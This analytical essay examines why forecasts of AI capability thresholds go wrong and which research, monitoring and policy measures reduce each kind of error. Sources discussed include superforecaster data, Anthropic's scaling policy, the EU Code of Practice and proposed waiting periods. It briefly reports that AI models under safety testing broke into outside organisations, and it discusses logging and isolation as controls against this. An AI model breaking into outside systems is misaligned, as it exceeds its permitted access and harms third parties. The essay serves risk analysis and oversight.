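When some forecasters do persistently better than others with the same public information, the others must have made avoidable errors. Researchers have good evidence of this from outside AI. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of people took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence services. The questions included whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership. Each year, the organisers called the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the next year.

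In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed the forecasts participants held 30 days before each answer was known. On the same 140 questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.14 for ordinary teams with training in probability and 0.19 for untrained individuals. The organisers had chosen the superforecasters for their earlier results, and pure luck would not have carried over to new questions.

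Satopää and colleagues split the error into three parts, which they explain with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

- *Information* is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster uses. Someone who sees neither toss should say 25%, for an average Brier score of 0.19. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, which improves the score to 0.125.
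- *Bias* is a consistent tendency to go too high or too low. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% without seeing a toss, and will be too high on average however often they play.
- *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome. Someone who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also say 50% or 0%, but at the wrong times, for a score of 0.25.

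This noise is in the forecaster's judgement, unlike the noise in a test score or the chance effect of a random seed. Forecasters can reduce it by judging more consistently, without any new facts.

In the tournament data, Satopää and colleagues attribute about 50% of the error to noise, 25% to bias and 25% to missing information. Training in probability helped almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers meant it to reduce bias. Superforecasters had less noise and bias than untrained individuals, and they used nearly twice as much of the relevant information.

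Bias, noise and missing information interact, since good information is of little use to a very noisy forecaster, so the share of error assigned to each depends on the order in which one fixes them. Satopää and colleagues therefore average over every order. Under their estimates for untrained individuals, fixing noise and bias first would remove a little under half of the expected error, and missing information would account for the rest. Under both methods, a large part of the error could be fixed without new information.

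These percentages can't be applied directly to AI. The model needs many events, because bias and noise can't be told apart in a forecast of a single event. It also assumes that events are roughly independent, which was fair for a tournament that covered both Ebola and bond yields. Satopää and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when many events reflect one underlying process, as they do in economic forecasting. AI benchmarks also seem to reflect one underlying process.

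The model also treats all evidence that isn't yet available as aleatory. That would probably include unpublished test results as well as chance events that haven't happened yet. Forecasts of capability thresholds need to separate the two, because a company can resolve uncertainty about a test result by publishing it.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. The median of the several hundred forecasts in the AI Digest survey should therefore contain little noise. The likely causes of its 20-point miss on Cybench are a bias that most respondents shared, information that most of them lacked, or chance in the outcome itself.

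### Who has been persistently better at forecasting AI?

The skills that made superforecasters good at geopolitics don't seem to have carried over to AI, where Todd found them among the least accurate groups. They may have learned to expect little change. In the tournament, the status quo changed on only about 19% of questions, and most other participants overestimated that figure. A habit of betting on the status quo would have made forecasts more accurate there but less accurate on AI benchmarks. If so, their errors on AI were mostly bias, and a few years of feedback might correct them.

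Some people who specialise in AI seem to have a lasting advantage. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points to Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by agents. Its estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 was about right. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, published four years later, were also roughly on track. Nardo thinks such forecasters did well simply by taking steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Anyone could have extrapolated the same trends from public data.

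The same forecasts did worse on politics and culture. Kokotajlo expected a large surge in AI propaganda, a prediction he now says was basically wrong, and *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, which has not happened. This matters because the date a threshold is crossed can depend on decisions by companies and governments as well as on how fast the technology improves.

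Two good scenarios are still a small sample, and people tend to remember the forecasters who turned out right. With 421 people in the AI Digest survey, someone was bound to do well by luck. Respondents' views on the long-run future didn't predict their success either. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance. A stronger test is whether the people near the top in 2025 do well again. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which will allow that comparison for anyone who entered both.

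### Errors that needed no new data

The Cybench miss shows how several errors can combine. The survey's organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%. They didn't know that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents' median forecast was 62%. If they had expected the same improvement from 45%, measured on the S-shaped scale that relates scores to ability, their median would have been about 71%. The outdated figure may therefore explain about 9 points of the 20-point miss.

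Epoch suggests two causes for the rest, based on the respondents' written reasons. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend and said the benchmark looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest their models were dangerous and attract scrutiny. Chance in the test explains less. The winning score came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks according to Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra reviewed her own answers. With that many tasks, the standard error is about 6 points.

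An outdated starting figure also hurt the revenue forecasts. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion. Growth by the same multiple from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between forecast and result.

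Other errors were simple mistakes. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, although the survey's background material implied that this was the highest possible score. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that they had drawn a graph in *AI 2027* incorrectly. Progress in time horizons was 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the published graph, but 104% when compared with a central path from the model the graph was meant to show.

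These errors are epistemic, although the entropy calculation leaves them out. None of them fits any of the four meanings of "unforecastable in principle". They did not result from chance or from the need for a long computation. The relevant facts existed, often in public, and everyone already knew which questions to ask.

The belief that companies would hide high scores is harder to classify. A company could have chosen to hide them, so the outcome was not settled when respondents answered. But respondents could have checked how companies had handled earlier results and considered what models would be able to do separately from what companies would report.

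Both the survey's respondents and the AI 2027 group were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and the reason is less clear. AI 2027 predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Epoch thought it unlikely that faulty questions were holding scores down. Different models had together solved 87% of the problems, so scores above the best model's 80.9% were possible. Epoch concluded that the shortfall might just be chance and that forecasters should not change their methods much because of it.

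### Sorting the sources of error

Each common source of error usually belongs to one kind, but it may move to another if what the forecaster knows or can find out changes.

| Source of error | Example | Usual kind | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed luck | Copies of a small Qwen model split into successes and failures | Aleatoric | With the seed and code the result is fixed, but finding it may require the whole training run, so it becomes computationally irreducible |
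| Test noise | Repeated runs of one model on software repairs differed by up to 6 points | Aleatoric for a single run | For a forecast of the model's average score, repeating the test makes it sample-reducible |
| Weak elicitation | GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time | Epistemic: missing measurement | For an outsider who can't test the model, no available data will reduce it |
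| Hidden inputs | Outsiders can't tell whether any training run has been larger than GPT-4.5's | Epistemic: missing measurement | If the company hasn't yet chosen the size of its next run, the error becomes one about a company decision |
| Wrong curve | Todd misread growth in benchmark scores | Epistemic: avoidable with existing data | If the data fit two curves equally well, it becomes a missing measurement |
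| New methods | o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24% | Epistemic for outsiders, since the developer already knows | Before anyone has found the method, the error is partly aleatoric, or an unposed question if nobody has imagined it |
| Company decisions | Respondents expected companies to hide high Cybench scores | Partly aleatoric until the company decides | Once the company has decided, it is epistemic for outsiders |
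| Changed definitions | OpenAI changed how it rates biological risk about three months after the survey closed | Unposed question, if the forecast has no option for a change | Adding that option turns it into an error about a company decision |
| Unlisted outcomes | Safety tests led to break-ins at outside organisations | Unposed question | Once someone lists the outcome, the error belongs to one of the other kinds |

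The same event can appear in different rows for different people. o3's score was a shock to survey respondents in December 2024, but OpenAI's staff had already seen it. Their uncertainty had come earlier, when they didn't know whether the method would work.

New methods are the hardest source of error to classify afterwards, because nobody can rerun the year to see how often researchers would have made the same discovery. The acceleration at Anthropic is also hard to classify. It may have surprised Lifland and colleagues because Anthropic had not published the relevant data, because their model had the wrong form, or because an event with a 4% chance happened. They examined several explanations, including different settings and changes to the model's structure, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

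## What research and monitoring would reduce each kind of error?

How much a developer should spend on improving a forecast depends on why the forecast is uncertain. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to prepare for its next model to cross a capability threshold. If the model crosses the threshold and the developer hasn't prepared, the damage is $10 million. Preparing costs $3 million and prevents all the damage. The chance of crossing is either 10% or 90%, and the two are equally likely.

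With no more information, the forecast is 50%. Doing nothing would cost 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so the developer should prepare, at a cost of 3. If the developer learned that the chance was 10%, it would do nothing, at an average cost of 1. If it learned that the chance was 90%, it would prepare, at a cost of 3. Learning which chance is right would therefore reduce the average cost from 3 to 2. With perfect foresight, the developer would prepare only in the half of cases where the model was going to cross, and the average cost would be 1.5.

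Now suppose the 50% is pure chance, as with a coin toss. The developer already knows the odds, so no study of them would help, and the cost stays at 3.

| What the developer learns before deciding | Average cost if the chance is 10% or 90% | Average cost if the chance is certainly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| The result of one direct test | 2.4 | 3 |
| The true chance | 2 | 3 |
| Whether the model will cross | 1.5 | 1.5 |

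(The direct test is the intrusion task from the earlier examples, which correctly separates the two cases nine times in ten.)

The same 50% forecast can therefore justify spending up to 1 on studying the odds, or nothing at all. If the damage were above 30 instead of 10, learning the odds would be worth nothing, because the developer should prepare even at a 10% chance. The entropy split between the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't change with the stakes, so it isn't enough to set a research budget. For the worst dangers, a developer may do more good by paying for safeguards than for better forecasts.

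The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly recommends considering more research first when a decision is hard because people lack knowledge, if they have the time and money. If the difficulty comes from chance, such as false alarms from a detector, the main remedy is a more reliable detector or a second, independent one. According to the report, research can also increase uncertainty by revealing problems that nobody had recognised. Such research can still be worth paying for, because it may help someone who was wrongly confident make a better decision.

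### Remedies for chance

Repeating small training runs shows how often training produces an ability. If a fifth of small runs produce it, a developer who trains one small model will miss it 80% of the time, but training 20 lowers that to about 1%. If each small run takes a thousandth of the computing power of the full run, all 20 take 2% of it. The developer would still need to know how the odds change with size.

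Once developers have estimated the odds of a crossing, they can publish them. In the example, preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 3 / 10, or 30%, but the cutoff depends on each organization's costs. A hospital that would lose 50 times as much from an unprepared crossing as it would spend on preparing should prepare at a 2% chance, while a shop that would lose only twice as much should wait for 50%. Neither can apply its cutoff if the developer announces only that a model "has not reached" a threshold.

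A safety margin helps when a test score is noisy. Suppose a threshold corresponds to a true score of 50 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. If testers raise the alarm only at scores of 50 or higher, they will miss a model that is exactly at the threshold half the time. If they raise it at 44 or higher, they will miss that model about 2% of the time but get more false alarms from weaker models.

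Anthropic's first safety policy included a margin of this kind, meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of policy changes that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model without stronger safeguards be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording is easier to comply with but gives outsiders no number to check.

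### Tests during training

If a developer can't find out whether a model will have an ability without training it, the best it can do is test the model often during training. The developer could pause a 90-day training run for tests ten times, about nine days apart. If it found a dangerous ability halfway through, it could tighten security immediately, rather than leave the model easier to steal for another six weeks. Partly trained models haven't yet had reinforcement learning, so testers would also need to give each saved version some extra training to estimate what the finished model could do.

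Testing more often can make each test worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval was reasonable when progress was slower. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest measurements suggest, the length of task that models can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months and more than threefold in six. Scheduling tests by increases in computing power instead of by date would adjust their frequency to the pace of development. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to combine the two approaches, testing after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

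*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Tests before internal use are important because employees may rely on a model for months before its release.

For thresholds that concern the pace of progress, even a test of the finished model comes late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which can be met if automation doubles the rate of progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models improve as much as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power alone. At double that rate, a year's improvement would match an 81-fold increase.

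Benchmark scores show such a change only after the research that caused it has been done. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing on November 10, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

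The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. An earlier dispute shows why acting on an expectation can be sensible. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter for safety, and probably too small to measure. A company that waited for clear evidence of a factor of two would have little time to respond.

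### Which measurements to pay for

When a developer acts on an expectation, the forecast behind it can be wrong, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material it had redacted from METR's assessment, to avoid helping other developers, included its forecasts of future models' scores. That concern is legitimate, because information about the size and method of a planned training run is commercially valuable.

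A developer could still let a few outsiders see everything and publish their conclusions. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have much the same access as employees. If such evaluators published the probability that the next model would cross each threshold, network owners could use these forecasts without learning how the developer trains its models. Readers would have to trust the evaluators, but over several years readers could check whether the probabilities were well calibrated.

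Linking old tests to new ones is cheaper and requires no confidential information. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 AI systems tested on both versions, which gives funders a concrete target. Developers often withdraw old models, so testers should run a replacement test on these models while they are still available.

Better elicitation can make a worthless test worth running. In the opening example, a single direct test cut the average loss from 3 to 2.4. Suppose, as in the earlier elicitation example, that there is a 30% risk that a poor set-up hides a strong model's ability. A model that fails the test then still has a 32% chance of crossing the threshold, which is above the 30% cutoff, so the developer should prepare whether the model passes or fails. The test can't change the decision, so it has no value. Fixing the set-up would restore its full value of 0.6.

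Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. But it thought the risk of seriously underrating its models was low.

Trials with people can show whether a model helps novices, but they can't test every threshold. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for helping a well-funded team develop new ones. The policy describes that team as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A trial large enough to detect a rise in success from 10% to 30% would need about 124 such teams and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The uncertainty about that threshold is epistemic, but nobody is likely to pay to remove it this way, so forecasters will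 have to rely on expert judgement and on tests of the separate steps.

### What earthquake engineers learned by reclassifying chance

Earthquake engineers once treated a large source of ignorance as chance. To design a nuclear power plant, they have to estimate how strongly the ground might shake. Few sites have recordings of strong earthquakes, so engineers combined recordings from many places. They treated the variation between places as if it were variation between earthquakes at a single place, which they call the ergodic assumption.

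Anderson and Brune (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, argued that this can't be right where the local ground and the seismic waves' route strongly affect the shaking. Those conditions are much the same in every earthquake on a given fault, so a site that shook more than average last time will probably do so again. They also pointed to precariously balanced rocks near California's San Andreas fault. Standard models, which attributed too much variation to chance, implied that shaking should have toppled more of these rocks.

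Treating the variation between sites as epistemic rather than aleatoric gives engineers a reason to study the site, though the change doesn't make a forecast any more precise. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2014), in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization*, expect the average estimate of the hazard to stay about the same, because the rise in epistemic uncertainty balances the fall in aleatoric uncertainty. They describe one such study at Thyspunt, a possible site for a nuclear plant in South Africa, a country with no recordings of strong earthquake shaking. Engineers measured how fast seismic waves travel through the ground in boreholes at 29 locations, then used the results to calculate how much the local rock would amplify an earthquake.

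*A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn, 2021) reports that accounting for the site alone reduces the variance (the square of the standard deviation) attributed to chance by about 30%. Accounting for the site, the source of the earthquake and the path of the waves reduces it by 60% to 70%. In the paper's own model of California, the standard deviation fell by 30% to 40%. A study of Taiwan found a fall of about 40%, according to *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2021).

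A change of this size greatly alters estimates of rare events. In a given earthquake, the chance of shaking at least three standard deviations above the typical level is about 1 in 740. If the standard deviation falls by 35% and the typical level stays the same, the chance of shaking that strong drops to about 1 in 500,000. The estimated danger may instead rise at a site that turns out to shake more than average. The remaining uncertainty is smallest near existing instruments and past earthquakes, so Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn see a case for installing more instruments near critical infrastructure.

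AI forecasters make a similar assumption when they fit one trend to models from every developer and use the scatter around it as the uncertainty about one company's next model. If that company's models are always above the trend, part of the scatter is predictable. To find out how much, testers need results from several generations of each developer's models on the same tests. The reduction in uncertainty may be smaller and less lasting than in earthquake engineering, because a developer can change its training methods between models, while the rock under a power plant barely changes in a century.

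### Finding the questions nobody asked

A forecaster can use measurements to answer a listed question, but adding questions to the list takes other methods, such as open-ended testing, in which people explore what a model does without a fixed set of tasks. Good's formula can help testers decide when to change their approach. If only 2 of their last 200 findings were of a kind seen once, there is about a 1% chance that the next will be of a new kind, as long as the same people keep using the same methods. These testers have probably found most of what they can find, so the money would be better spent on people with different experience.

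Incident reports let companies learn from each other's unexpected incidents. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to search its own test records. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. A shared format that covers both what the model did and how the harm came about would help other companies recognise the same weakness in their own systems.

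That search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records. Under its policy, the company now plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Logging everything is expensive, and a standard value-of-information calculation would undervalue it, because much of the benefit comes from being able to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet.

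Developers also need to revise their lists of thresholds. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. One revision added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Later revisions clarified what Anthropic meant by doubling the rate of progress and rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. These changes probably improved the policy, but each one can spoil an existing forecast, as happened when OpenAI dropped persuasion. Developers could limit the damage by reporting results against an old threshold for a year after replacing it.

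Some precautions work even against dangers nobody has forecast. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They think such guarantees are hard to give for AI models, because developers don't design the internal workings by hand and can't fully explain them. But developers can give guarantees about a model's surroundings. If Anthropic's test machines had had no physical connection to the internet, its models could not have used them to break into outside companies, even if nobody had forecast a break-in.

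### What Anthropic and the EU ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, manage serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Touzet and colleagues note that the code also asks developers to model risks, which means tracing the steps from a hazard to the harm it could cause and estimating how likely and serious that harm is.

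| Kind of error | Anthropic's policy | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A strong argument that the risk is low | A safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable |
| Irreducible computation | Thresholds for research speed that can be met by expectation | Lighter tests at chosen points throughout development |
| Missing measurements | Risk reports, some with outside review | Thorough elicitation, and independent evaluators in many cases |
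| Unposed questions | Logs of development work, and frequent revisions | Open-ended testing, incident reports and a yearly review of the framework |

The code also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they have to state their assumptions. These are capability threshold forecasts by the people with the best information. However, developers send the full document to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary. If they published the estimates, outsiders could score them and learn how much inside information improves a forecast.

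Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet describe in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is honest and lets testers replace a weak test, but it leaves forecasters without the test and the rule for passing it, which are two of the four parts of a usable forecast. Another reason for caution is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

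The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic can't commit to the stricter industry-wide standard unilaterally. A forecast that a model will cross a threshold therefore doesn't show which safeguards will be in place when it does.

### Asking whether instead of when

Forecasters can sometimes reduce uncertainty by changing the question. In the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish "easy calls and hard calls". They class the arrival date of dangerous AI as a hard call in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, and don't claim to be able to predict it. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped to warn the US government in 1939 that nuclear weapons were possible. He had foreseen the chain reaction that would make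 them work, but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later, the estimate was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. The estimate moved 16 years earlier in two years, but the view that such AI was likely within a few decades did not need to change.

Predicting whether a model will cross a threshold within a given period can be much easier than predicting when. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that some model will cross within two years, spread evenly over the eight quarters, so that each quarter has about an 11% chance. The forecaster then has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a model will cross within two years, but 3.17 bits about when, counting "later or never" as a ninth answer. Someone who needs two years to replace vulnerable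 software can act on the 90% forecast without knowing the quarter.

A forecast of whether AI will cross a threshold is often too vague to be useful if it has no deadline. The claim that AI will *eventually* cross it can never be shown to be wrong, and it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend this year. Such forecasts aren't always easy to make, either, since people can be confident about a technology that never becomes practical. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world has to act without knowing the date. That is sound advice for preparations that take a long time or cost little, but the case for expensive measures still depends on how soon the danger is likely to arrive.

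A good compromise is to base the forecast's deadline on the decision it informs. If network owners need 18 months to prepare, the most useful question is whether any model will cross the threshold within 18 months. Forecasters can answer it with a probability every quarter and score the results.

### The cost of the wrong label

If people mistake ignorance for chance, they stop doing research too soon. In the opening example, a developer that wrongly believed the 50% was pure chance would pay 3 to prepare every time, when it could have cut the average cost to 2 by learning the odds. The loss can continue for years, because people don't look for evidence they believe can't exist.

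If people mistake chance for ignorance, they put off precautions while they wait for an answer that research can't give. Suppose the 50% really is pure chance, and the developer delays its preparations until it finishes a study of the odds. Suppose also that a fifth of any crossings would happen before the study ends. There is then a 10% chance of an unprepared crossing, which costs 10. Otherwise the study shows nothing new and the developer prepares anyway, for 3. The average cost is

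0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7,

compared with 3 for preparing immediately, and the developer has also paid for the study.

Even when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, research has to be quick to be useful. If a study would reveal whether the chance of a crossing is 10% or 90%, and a fifth of crossings would happen before it ends, waiting for it gives an average loss of 2.63, compared with 3 for preparing immediately. But if more than about 32% of crossings would happen before the study ends, the developer should prepare without waiting. The developer can also begin the inexpensive or slow parts of the preparation while the study is under way.

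Another mistake is to treat chance as something nobody can influence. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right even if the outcome is partly random, because people may be able to change the process that produces an aleatoric outcome they can't predict. A developer might reduce the damage from 10 to 5 with better safeguards, or decide not to train the model.

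### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays some uses of a new model for a fixed time after training, whether or not anyone expects the model to be dangerous, so it works without a forecast. In the opening example, suppose that tests during the wait reveal whether the model has crossed the threshold, and that the developer can finish preparing before the wait ends. The developer then pays for preparations only when they are needed, so its average cost is 1.5 plus the cost of waiting, even if the 50% is pure chance. Waiting is the better choice if it costs less than 1.5.

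Amodei proposes a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results of its model:

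| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for each improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days for each improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays can be longer than a single waiting period, probably because each new model in the chain has to wait in turn. The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He also says the uncertainty is high. A government can impose the rule without the model's forecasts, which may be wrong, but it needs them to judge whether the rule is strict enough.

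Delaying one training run gains much less time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the company could keep improving its methods and use them when training began.

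Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company may give up much of its lead without delaying the whole field by much. Anthropic's main purpose was to improve its security and the model's alignment, so the benefit depends on what its staff achieved in that time as well as on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

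Critics think the voluntary measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extreme level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

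Governments could also build tools for slowing AI development, even if they don't yet know whether they will need them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They acknowledged that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. That uncertainty makes the option to slow down more valuable, because a government with this option can respond to what happens instead of relying on a forecast.

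Waiting periods still require some measurement, since someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than the last. Developers could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, unless the rule counted them together. The wait is useful only if testers spend it looking for problems, including ones that aren't on their list. Amodei's proposed wait restricts only the use of a model to improve its successors, so network owners would get no extra time to fix their systems unless the developer also delayed the model's release.
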